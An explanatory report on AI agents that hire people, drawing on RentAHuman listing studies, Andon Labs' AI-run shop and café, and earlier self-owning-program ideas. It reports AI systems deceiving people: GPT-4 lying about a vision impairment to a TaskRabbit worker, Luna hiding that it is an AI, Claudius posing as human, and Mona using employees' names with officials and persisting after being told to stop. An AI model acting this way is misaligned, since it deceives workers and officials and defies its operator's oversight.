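# AI agents that hire people through informal online channels: reputation, accountability and tax visibility

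## What it means for software to hire a person

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. With these tools, it can advertise a small job, choose someone from the replies, check the result and send the money. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened so that agents could hire people for errands in the physical world, and its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now shows a count of more than 787,000 profiles. Agents can also hire without a special website by using an informal channel, meaning a forum, classified-ad site, messaging group or social network where the two sides deal with and pay each other directly.

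A program cannot be a party to a contract, so it cannot hire anyone in the legal sense. A lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman out of curiosity writes in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* that an agent has no legal identity, so some person or firm must be responsible for any deal it makes with a worker. That might be the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. Saying that an agent hired someone therefore means that it chose and paid the worker, but leaves open who owes the money. The obvious candidate is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts. The worker is whoever does the paid task, whatever the law calls the relationship.

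Agents already routinely ask people for things such as a missing detail, a password, or permission for an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, classes this as escalation rather than delegation of a whole job. The person asked is usually the operator, who already wants the project to succeed, whereas a stranger hired through a market wants the fee. Hiring a stranger therefore also means settling whether the worker consents, which country's law applies, which tasks should be off limits, how to check the evidence, and how much the agent may spend. The review found partial solutions in existing software, but no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking people across institutions. It also warned that paid help can let an agent exceed its own technical limits. For example, software confined to a server can pay somebody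 to stand in a street or to log in under their own name.

### A photograph for $25

Suppose a company maintains an online map and wants to know whether a shop in a distant town is still trading. The company's agent can read the shop's website, which may be years out of date, but it can't see the shopfront. It offers $25 to anyone nearby who will photograph the shopfront today. A stranger walks over, takes the picture and sends it. The agent checks the picture against the address and pays.

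The example is deliberately dull and close to real listings. RentAHuman suggests inspecting a storefront as a sample errand, and the price is also typical. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on the site one day in February 2026. After excluding two joke listings at around a million dollars each, they found a median price of $25 per worker.

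Even in this job, one side has to go first and risk being cheated. If the worker sends the photograph before being paid, the agent already has it and may never pay. If the agent pays first, the worker can keep the $25 and stay at home, or send an old picture from the web. Neither side would sensibly go to court over $25, even if they knew whom to sue.

### What an intermediary does

The usual fix is to put a business between the two strangers. *The Economics of Labor Market Intermediation* (Autor, 2008) defines labour market intermediaries as bodies that stand between workers and firms and help, inform or regulate how the two sides find each other, how the work gets done, and how they resolve conflicts. Temp agencies and online task platforms both fit that description. The services that matter for the photograph are more mundane, and the value of each is easiest to see when the intermediary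 is taken away.

| Service | The $25 photograph on a platform | The same job in a forum or messaging group |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The platform can verify the worker's profile and the hirer's account | Each side sees a username, possibly created that morning |
| Matching | The agent searches by place, skill and price | The agent posts a message and picks from whoever answers |
| Terms | A form sets out the task, the price and the proof | Whatever the two of them write in the chat |
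| Escrow (a third party holds the payment until the hirer accepts the work) | The platform holds the $25 | One side takes the risk of going first |
| Disputes | The platform can rule on whether the photograph was good enough | Public complaint, or an appeal to a volunteer moderator |
| Screening of tasks | The platform can reject a harmful listing | A moderator may notice, or not |
| Records | One business can keep the listing, the messages and the payment together | Pieces sit with the chat service, the payment company and the two parties |
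| Tax reports | The platform may have to report what the worker earned | No platform exists to report; any duty falls on the payer or the payment company |

When hiring moves to a messaging group, the two sides can still find each other and agree on terms, though more roughly. Records still exist, but only as fragments that somebody would have to collect. The two sides lose everything that depends on a neutral party with some power over both of them: escrow, rulings on disputes, and the rejection of bad tasks before anyone sees them.

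Craigslist warns users that it offers no "buyer protection" or "seller certification", in safety tips that the City of Clarkston, Georgia, reprints for residents in *Craigslist Safety Zone*. The first tip is to deal locally and meet the other person, which is sound advice that an agent cannot follow. Craigslist also tells users to avoid deals that involve escrow. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Internet Escrow Scams* shows why, with the example of a student shopping for a laptop on a classifieds site. The seller tells her that eBay will hold her money until she has tried the machine, but the email with the eBay logo comes from a lookalike address and asks for gift cards. Strangers in an informal channel therefore can't easily add escrow themselves, because the person who proposes the escrow service may also own it.

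The platform column of the table describes what an intermediary can do, but real platforms do less. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and ran them over their 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, with one false alarm, and caught every listing the researchers had marked by hand as a security concern. The site was not applying even such basic checks at the time. The worker may therefore lose less protection than the table suggests when the photograph job moves from a young platform to a messaging group.

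### Four arrangements

Cases of "AI hires human" differ a good deal in how easily a worker could find a responsible party. News coverage tends to treat them alike, but it helps to separate four of them.

In the most ordinary case, a company uses software to manage its staff. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found AI systems in three roles. In one of these, manager, the system directed people's work and displaced the social relations through which they used to negotiate it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But according to Fortune (2026), the startup Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay. Here, a task such as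 taking a photograph would be part of an employee's shift.

Some agents also hire through a platform for a known operator, though nobody can say how often the agent itself does the hiring. About a third of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. The operator may be known only to the platform, which has their account details. A worker hired to photograph a shop may see just a display name and a task description, with no way to tell whether a person or a program will look at the picture.

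An agent can also hire through an informal channel on behalf of a known operator. The best-documented case is again Luna, before the shop opened. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them after the job and left a review. It also set up profiles on Craigslist and two job sites and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to verify the business. Yelp is a borderline example because it offers ratings, but Luna dealt directly with the painters. A painter whom Luna failed to pay could have sent the bill to Andon Labs. This is one company's account of its own publicity-friendly experiment, so it shows that such hiring is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. Offering someone in a messaging group $25 to take a photograph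 would require less of an agent than fitting out a shop did.

The hard case is an agent whose operator cannot be found. The agent posts under a name with no verified legal identity behind it and pays from an account that the worker cannot trace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on agents that direct people to commit crimes, describes the chain that leads to this situation: a user gives the agent a goal, the agent gives a person a task, and responsibility becomes more diffuse at each step. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a partial remedy called "thin identification", which ties each agent to the humans behind it so that the law can hold those humans to account. The paper argues that this won't suffice if agents come to pursue goals that their principals could not predict.

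The published evidence from 2026 includes no observed hire by an agent without a traceable operator. Mehta and Deshkumar saw sessions that looked autonomous but could not rule out a person behind them. The lack of observed cases is hard to interpret. A hire of this sort in a private messaging group would leave outsiders almost nothing to count, so such hires could be rare or just well hidden.

A hidden operator is also different from a nonexistent one, because somebody could, in principle, uncover the hidden one. The idea of a hirer with nobody behind it is older than the technology, and its history explains a lot about how people now think of the problem.

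### Companies and programs with nobody inside

Legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* includes a chapter called "The Story of a Personless Corporation", which JURIST retells. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions over to computers, and finally buys back its own shares, so that it has no owners either. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice, since the company's operations and legal status would stay much the same.

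Dan-Cohen's company got rid of its people, whereas the agents of 2026 look for people to hire. His company is still a corporation with a registered name and assets, so an unpaid photographer could sue it, and loses rather little in practice from the absence of humans. But if the photographer is hired by an agent with no legal person behind it, there is nobody to claim against.

The version without a legal person came from the early Bitcoin community. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz first described programs that pay their own running costs with Bitcoin they earn in 2011, and the developer Gregory Maxwell developed the idea in the same discussion. In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) imagined a file-storage service that charges users by the day and by the download and spends its income on server space. When it earns enough, it rents a second server and starts a copy of itself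 there.

StorJ needs people for two things. It buys graphic design through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, and shows the old and new designs to different users to see which does better. That way it can measure a design "without actually understanding it itself", as Maxwell put it. It also needs someone to tell it how to install itself with an unfamiliar hosting company, and here a bad answer could ruin it. Maxwell assumed a program too simple to recognise a bad proposal. His solution was to make bad proposals unprofitable:

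1. StorJ asks for offers. Whoever makes one supplies an installation script and puts up the full cost of the new copy, plus something extra.
2. StorJ pays the new host the minimum needed to start, then runs a battery of tests.
3. If the copy passes, StorJ sends it customers, at first through its own servers so that it can watch what happens. The copy pays back a share of its profits.
4. If payments stop or customers complain, StorJ shuts the copy down and keeps the money. If the copy proves itself, the person gets the investment back with interest.

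Maxwell gave no formula for when cheating pays. If the deposit is *D*, the interest rate is *r*, and the most a cheat could steal is *G*, an honest supplier gains *rD* and a dishonest one gains at most *G* − *D*. Cheating therefore pays more than honesty only if *G* is greater than *D*(1 + *r*). The small first payment and the supervised traffic are meant to keep *G* low.

Requiring a deposit is a clever design for an investment, but it suits an errand poorly. Few people would send a deposit to an anonymous account for the chance to earn $25 by taking a photograph, and anyone asked to would be right to suspect a scam. A simpler alternative is to withhold the fee until the picture arrives, which protects the agent but puts all the risk on the worker.

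Early writers worried mostly that the program would be cheated. Bitcoin Wiki describes agents that post contracts on freelancer forums, and notes that people who lose money to a cheat can warn others or go to court, while a program can do neither. The worker has some protection, because a dispute mediator holds the coins and releases them if a test shows that the new work is better than the old, but Bitcoin Wiki still treats the software as the weaker party. When the agent's operator stays hidden, the worker is the weaker party. A current agent can judge a photograph tolerably well and has its operator to look after its interests, but the photographer it hires has no one to take to court.

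Mike Hearn, a Google engineer and Bitcoin developer, brought the idea to a wider audience with a talk at the Turing Festival in 2013. His example was a driverless taxi that owns itself. Reason's *The Coming Robotic World*, written that year, describes how the car would collect fares, pay for its own fuel and repairs, and lend its surplus to a new car that would own itself once it had repaid the loan. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn says the cars would also pay human programmers to improve their code and, as in Maxwell's design test, try the new version on half of their rides before deciding whether to keep it.

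Hearn called this a thought experiment. David Bailey, a professor at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he couldn't see it happening, because big fleet operators could buy and produce more cheaply at scale and would beat cars that worked for themselves. The hiring documented in 2026 looks closer to what Bailey described, since companies and individuals are behind the agents. One reason is that a program cannot hold its own bank account or card, as Reason pointed out, which is why the earlier schemes all ran on Bitcoin. Luna spends from a corporate credit card, and the lawyer writing in JURIST found that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected there, 13 quoted a price in cryptocurrency.

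## How an agent finds, instructs, checks and pays workers

An agent follows the same steps whether it hires someone to take a $25 photograph or to mind a shop. It splits a goal into tasks, advertises the ones it can't do itself, chooses a person, gives instructions, checks the work, pays, and rates the worker or at least records how the job went. Each step requires a tool, such as an email account or a phone line, and nearly every step also requires something that only a person or a company can supply.

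| Step | What the agent needs | What a person or company still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Split the goal into tasks | A way of telling which parts it can't do itself | The goal and the budget |
| Advertise | An account on a job site, classified site or forum | A name for the account, and company papers if the site wants them |
| Choose | An inbox, and a phone line if it holds interviews | A legal employer, if the work is a job rather than an errand |
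| Instruct | Email, chat or phone, and a record of what it has already said | Keys, premises, and authority to act for the business |
| Check | Photographs, camera feeds, receipts, or reports from other people | Someone on the spot when the evidence is poor |
| Pay | A card or digital wallet | The bank account behind the card and, for employees, a payroll |
| Rate | An account that can post reviews, or a private file on the worker | The name behind the account |

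Most of what the right-hand column lists is easy for a company, which can open a bank account or sign a lease in an afternoon. An agent that hires people uses somebody's legal identity and can do as much as that identity allows.

### Early attempts, 2023 to 2025

The best-known early case covered only a small part of this loop. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined the model before its release. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a platform for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker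 solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 had human help in hiring the worker, though people often retell the story as if it acted alone. The model had no working browser, so a researcher described the web pages to it and carried out the clicks and typing it asked for. A researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. GPT-4's own contribution was what it said to the worker, including the lie.

Two years later, agents could pay for physical help but didn't have to look for it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines the startup had installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took special orders from customers over Slack. When an agent needed someone to refill a machine, it could ask Andon Labs, which might do the job for a fee. Because the agent's only source of labour was the company running the experiment,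 it didn't have to advertise the job or assess a stranger.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs took on both of those problems with Andon Market, which opened in April 2026 in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab signed a three-year lease and asked its agent, Luna, to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a company payment card and a budget of $100,000. At $7,500 a month, the lease commits the lab to $270,000 in rent, more than the agent's whole budget. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which The Next Web identifies as Sonnet 4.6 and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) identifies as Opus 4.8.

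Luna had to choose a type of shop before it could work out whom to hire. It settled on a boutique selling books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Andon Labs, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, says the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". The lab left Luna to work this out, which took only modest planning because a shop obviously needs someone to unlock the door. The lab handled some of the harder tasks itself, such as permits.

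Claw Times, citing the lab's launch post, reports that Luna had its job listings live within five minutes of starting work. The company papers it uploaded probably helped. An agent without a company would have had no such papers and might have had to use a forum that doesn't require them.

Luna had more trouble finding a tradesman. It eventually hired painters through Yelp, but The Next Web reports that it also tried to hire one based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront, apparently because it got stuck around the letter A in a Yelp location menu. The error did little harm because a painter in Afghanistan was not going to travel to the job. A less obvious location error could go unnoticed in a job like the shop photograph, where the worker's main qualification is being in the right place. The agent might pay someone in the wrong town who sends a plausible picture.

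Good Morning America reports that Luna invited 20 candidates for the permanent jobs to phone interviews and made offers to a handful. Lukas Petersson, who founded the lab with Axel Backlund, said that Luna sometimes offered the job after about three minutes and at other times set very high standards. It turned down people with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail. The founders had thought that applicants who understood AI would suit the shop, but they say they did not intervene.

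Two people took full-time jobs, and Luna had hired three by August, according to Pirate Wires. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs them all. The lab's launch post, quoted by Fortune, promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now." The promise is much better for the workers, but it makes the experiment less informative about hiring in informal channels, because these workers never had to wonder whether a program would pay them.

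Even so, one of them, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment, Moneywise reports. He said the interview left him impressed and "a little jarred". A stranger who gets a call about a job can't easily tell an honest agent from a dishonest one.

### What Luna did not tell applicants

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web quotes it as saying that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, also says Luna withheld the information when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. Claw Times says Luna hired both of its first employees without telling them. The narrower claim, that Luna kept quiet but answered if asked, fits better with daily.dev's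 summary of the lab's account.

Luna is probably right that disclosing that the manager is a program would put off some applicants, and many human recruiters leave awkward facts out of a listing for the same reason. But those applicants have the most reason to want to know, because they care whether their manager is a program.

Luna's silence is milder than GPT-4's invented eye problem, but other agents have continued to pose as people. Claudius, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom in an earlier project with Andon Labs, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Mona, which manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona expected officials to answer a human name faster. When Andon Labs told Mona to stop, it did so again under a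 different employee's name.

The licensing emails are relevant to hiring because Mona had worked out that a human name gets better service, which would also be true in any forum where people ignore bots. Mona kept using a human name even after its operator told it to stop.

### Giving instructions and paying

Once people had started work, Luna mostly had trouble keeping track of things. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also couldn't reproduce its own logo, a moon with a face, so each version on the merchandise and the mural was slightly different.

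A less obvious problem is that a worker may be unable to make sales when the agent is offline. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market. Customers there order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. A human manager normally leaves staff able to make sales while away, but Luna had kept that task for itself. The pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other, and sometimes did not reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

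*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days into the agent's job, complains of "vendors who ghost me" and of broken tools.

 

*On Running a Real Business* also says that revenue was growing, but the agent was reporting its own results, and the shop had still not made a profit by August. The complaint about vendors is easier to believe, because Luna can only send another email when a contractor stops answering, whereas a human customer may visit in person.

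Paying was the simplest step. Luna paid the painters only after they had done the work, so they bore the risk of not being paid, while the lab guaranteed wages, so those did not depend on Luna. The lab's earlier work with Anthropic suggests some caution about letting an agent control money, because staff in the lunchroom talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Better tools and a newer model later improved that shop's revenue, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found its agents naive about contracts and imposters. An agent with a card can pay people, but paying the right person for work they actually did depends on checking beforehand.

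### The dismissal of August 2026

The best-documented failure of checking at Andon Market ended with a worker losing their job. TechFeed, a Japanese site, summarises The Decoder's report of the case. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was late 17 times, once opening the shop 68 minutes late with nobody else on duty. Luna logged only six of these late arrivals. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

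Luna had forgotten the handbook. An agent of this kind can keep only so much text in view at once, and it has to look up anything older in stored notes, which it does only if something prompts it to look. The prompt came from Andon Labs:

1. The lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was a good fit.
2. Luna found the rules but proposed only a warning.
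3. A member of the lab's staff pointed out that the worker had already received warnings, including a written one.
4. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. It offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.
5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also stresses that Luna did not spot the pattern by itself. Andon Labs called the case the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, though "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". "Fired" overstates what Luna did, because the lab noticed the problem, raised it twice and put the decision into effect. Luna wrote the case for dismissal in between.

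Accounts of the preceding months don't quite agree. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier report by the lab in which Luna and Mona, between them, approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods. Neither describes Luna doing anything that affected the worker's contract until the lab stepped in.

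Petersson said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", according to an article from the business magazine Inc. that The Star republished. Luna was lenient with this worker for a while, but only because it forgot the rules, and workers can't rely on that kind of leniency. Luna's inattention worked against the employee when the agent approved a schedule of seven shifts in a week, which may have broken California labour law.

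### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 with Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted by Euronews (2026), said that Mona had worked out that someone needed to make the coffee, advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed applicants by phone. The lab got much the same result in San Francisco with a different company's model, so Luna's success at recruitment there seems less likely to have been luck.

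Whether Mona could deal with the authorities itself depended on identity checks. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website. Mona could file the form itself because the site did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to official services. It attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

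In the café, the baristas ended up checking the decisions of Mona, the AI manager. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it proposed using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Someone hired for a single errand would have less opportunity and less reason to correct the agent.

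Mona often tried to undo its mistakes by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison, a software developer, objects that experiments like this "steal time from people" who never agreed to take part, and thinks that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others. His examples are suppliers and the police, but job applicants are in a similar position. Most of the 20 people whom Luna interviewed gave their time and got no job. The same happens to applicants at any employer, though, and Luna's jobs were real. The objection is stronger when the agent wastes people's time through carelessness, for example by offering work to a painter on another continent. Human approval would catch many such errors, but it would also bring back the manager whom the agent was supposed to replace.

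PBS reported that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had under $5,000 left of a starting budget of about $21,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by 12 November the café was logging fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's token costs, the fees for running the model, matched or exceeded sales, even before counting coffee beans and baristas' wages. An errand needs far less supervision than a café, so these figures don't carry over directly, but several dollars in token fees would still add noticeably to the cost of a $25 photograph.

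### Where the loop still fails

Luna's lapses could be the fault of one model or of a badly designed memory. Andon Labs tested the first possibility by replaying the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models did so more consistently, except for GPT-5.6 Terra, which never did. In a further test, GPT-4o, a much older model, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. Stronger models therefore seem more willing to act on a bad record when somebody shows it to them. The replays give little evidence of whether they would have noticed the lateness without help, which is the step that failed in the shop.

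The search for a replacement went worse. The new candidate's application contained several warning signs, yet the models favoured hiring in all 21 replays and interpreted frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After the lab reminded them what had gone wrong with the previous worker, they favoured checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna tried to do so but could not reach any referees. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and then recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate was turned down only after the lab made one confirmed reference a condition of hiring.

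The founders say they left the original recruitment to Luna, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that every decision of consequence at the shop has followed a human prompt. Agents can now turn a goal into jobs, publish a listing, hold an interview, write instructions and send a payment without a researcher to operate the browser, as GPT-4 needed. They are bad at noticing problems, remembering their own rules for more than a few weeks, and rejecting candidates whose stories they can't confirm. The same weaknesses affect how they rate workers. Luna could post a review of its painters, but its private record of an employee left out most of the late arrivals.

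A one-off errand like the photographer's avoids some of these problems because it needs no rota or handbook and may be over in an hour. The agent still has to choose the person and check the picture, and a forum or messaging group would give it less information for this than Indeed gave Luna. None of the hires documented up to December 2026 took place in a forum or messaging group; the nearest are Luna's painters from Yelp and its listing on Craigslist. An agent hiring in such a group would choose among usernames, with no referees to call and perhaps no lab requiring reference checks.

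## Who is doing the hiring: evidence from RentAHuman

Andon Labs can describe Luna's hires in detail because it ran the experiment. Measuring how often agents hire strangers requires public listings, and in 2026 nearly all of those were on RentAHuman. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched three marketplaces on 31 May and retrieved 981 records. RentAHuman supplied 980 and Human Pages supplied one, while GoHireHumans had no jobs.

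RentAHuman is an intermediary, so its numbers are only indirect evidence of hiring in forums and messaging groups, where nobody publishes a list of jobs. Hirers who want to leave no record also have a reason to use those channels instead of RentAHuman.

### How an agent posts a job

A person posts a job on RentAHuman by filling in a form on the website. Software has two other routes. One is an API, a set of web addresses that a program can call to search profiles or create a listing. The other is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools, which lets an agent hire someone much as it would run a web search. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's manual for the MCP route as it stood in May 2026. The procedure is short:

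1. The agent registers with a name and an email address, or uses a code to link itself to its operator's account.
2. It searches profiles by skill and price and messages someone, or it posts a "bounty", the site's word for a listing, with anywhere from 1 to 500 places.
3. It reads the applications and accepts or rejects each one.
4. When it hires a particular person, the site sends back a link to a checkout page, and the money paid there goes into escrow. Large business accounts can pay after the work instead.
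5. The worker sends proof. The agent releases the money, or opens a dispute that freezes it until an administrator decides. If the agent does nothing, the worker gets the money automatically, two days after the deadline in the manual's example.

An agent can register without human help, but for some bookings the manual expects the human operator to open the checkout page and pay. An agent with a card could presumably do this itself. A public listing looks the same either way, so outsiders can't tell whether a person approved the spending.

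### Many workers and few jobs

RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 and had 130 sign-ups by the next morning. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that more than 590,000 people had registered by mid-March. Co-founder Patricia Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed, or about one for every hundred registered workers. In December, the site's front page showed the number of profiles but not the number of completed jobs.

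The number of jobs on offer is also smaller than it looks. Becher counts 11,300 active bounties. Three weeks earlier, the front page gave a total of 12,049, but Mehta and Deshkumar could download only 303 listings. Those listings had exactly 12,049 places for workers, because some were for hundreds of people to do the same small task. Since the totals match exactly, the front page was probably counting places in the current listings, though Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that it showed a running total of places since the launch. Becher's figure may well count places too.

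Few of those places had been taken. Mehta and Deshkumar report 295 filled places (2.4% of the total) in their text but a fill rate of 0.8% in their table. The text also describes the 295 as listings, which can't be right, since only 48 listings had the status "assigned" or "partially filled". Those 48 are 16% of all listings. This percentage is a better guide to the chance that someone takes an ordinary errand, because a few mass listings with hundreds of empty places lower the share of places filled.

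The study also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The lower one is more likely to be right because it equals the sum of the figures for the three posting routes and fits the reported share of views that led to an application. Even on the lower count, about a hundred people applied for every place filled.

A reporter's experience was in line with these figures. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of WIRED offered his time at $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs himself, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days.

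*RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the company's investor Y Combinator, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Becher reports that hirers pay no subscription, though the site takes a cut of each payout, and that workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. About 2,000 of these subscriptions would account for the full $20,000. If they were the source, RentAHuman's early income came largely from people looking for work.

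### People, scripts and agents

People were posting jobs alongside agents from the start, as heise online's *Rent a human* noted in February. They were still posting most of the jobs in October, according to the founder, Alexander Liteplo. His claim is easy to believe because it undercuts the company's marketing. But he described these people to Pérez Colomé as "humans who run or use agents", which could include both those who write their own listings and those who approve drafts written by their agents.

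A job that appears to come from an AI may come from a person. That October, someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student who wanted to try the site. Futurism's *Liberation Day* calls holding signs the site's "go-to gig" and mentions the "human handlers" of one agent that hired someone. Y Combinator's profile lists more useful work, including recording household chores to train robots and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, but this is the company's own pitch.

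Two studies give numbers for how much of the posting agents do, and the numbers look very different.

Mehta and Deshkumar checked how each listing reached the site. RentAHuman gives every poster an identifier whose prefix depends on how they logged in, so a poster can't simply choose it. Of the 303 listings from February, 47 came through MCP and 52 through the API, or 32.7% combined. The rest came through the website.

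YeckehZaare identified requesters by their labels, which the user or the platform sets and nobody verifies. Removing adverts and other records that contained no request left 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 (9%) had a label or link pointing to an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other".

The figures of a third in February and a tenth in May do not show that the share of agents fell. If Mehta and Deshkumar had counted labels in the February data, they would have found no agents, because 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", two "other" and one "founder". At least 96 of the 99 listings that came through software routes therefore had a "human" label.

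| Who posts the listing | Counted in the 32.7% (route)? | Counted in the 9% (label)? |
|---|---|---|
| A person using the website | No | No, if the label is accurate |
| A person running a script through the API | Yes | No, if the label is accurate |
| An agent connected through MCP | Yes | Only if the label says so |
| An agent operating the website through a browser | No | Only if the label says so |

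Neither number is an estimate of how many listings an agent decided to post. The 32.7% also reflects an unusual fortnight. More than half of the February listings were posted in the launch week, and the share arriving through software routes fell to 24.3% afterward. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 listings, so the habits of a few developers could change the figure substantially.

Mehta and Deshkumar argue, with good evidence, that many of the 99 were automated. The median gap between posts was four minutes on the software routes and 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings gave workers an address beginning 127.0.0.1 for their results. That address always refers to the computer using it, so workers who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own machines. Software probably wrote these listings without anyone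 checking them.

A person with a short script can post 20 listings in ten minutes, so rapid posting is weak evidence that an agent made the decision to hire. An account named "Cursor Agent" provides better evidence. It posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, so a coding assistant may have been outsourcing part of its work, perhaps without the developer noticing. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and the explanation "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think an agent probably wrote this listing, but it is also the kind of joke a person might make on a site called RentAHuman.

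Workers had even less information about who was hiring them than the researchers did. The hirers they saw were nearly always labelled "human" and could change their display names, which makes it hard to judge a hirer by reputation.

### Abuse and the test of screening rules

Low listing prices made some unpleasant jobs cheap to buy. Mehta and Deshkumar independently read all 303 listings and sorted those that raised security concerns into six classes.

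| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonation of another person | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 |

The largest class is also the least clearly harmful. Seven of its 12 listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. A request to photograph a shopfront could easily fall into the same class. The researchers worry that workers see only the immediate instruction and cannot learn what the information is for. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto whose listing also never explained its purpose, though nothing suggests that the job was harmful. It offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it,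 and someone did.

The other classes are more worrying, but they are not unique to agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. The share on RentAHuman was lower, though their study gives two different totals.

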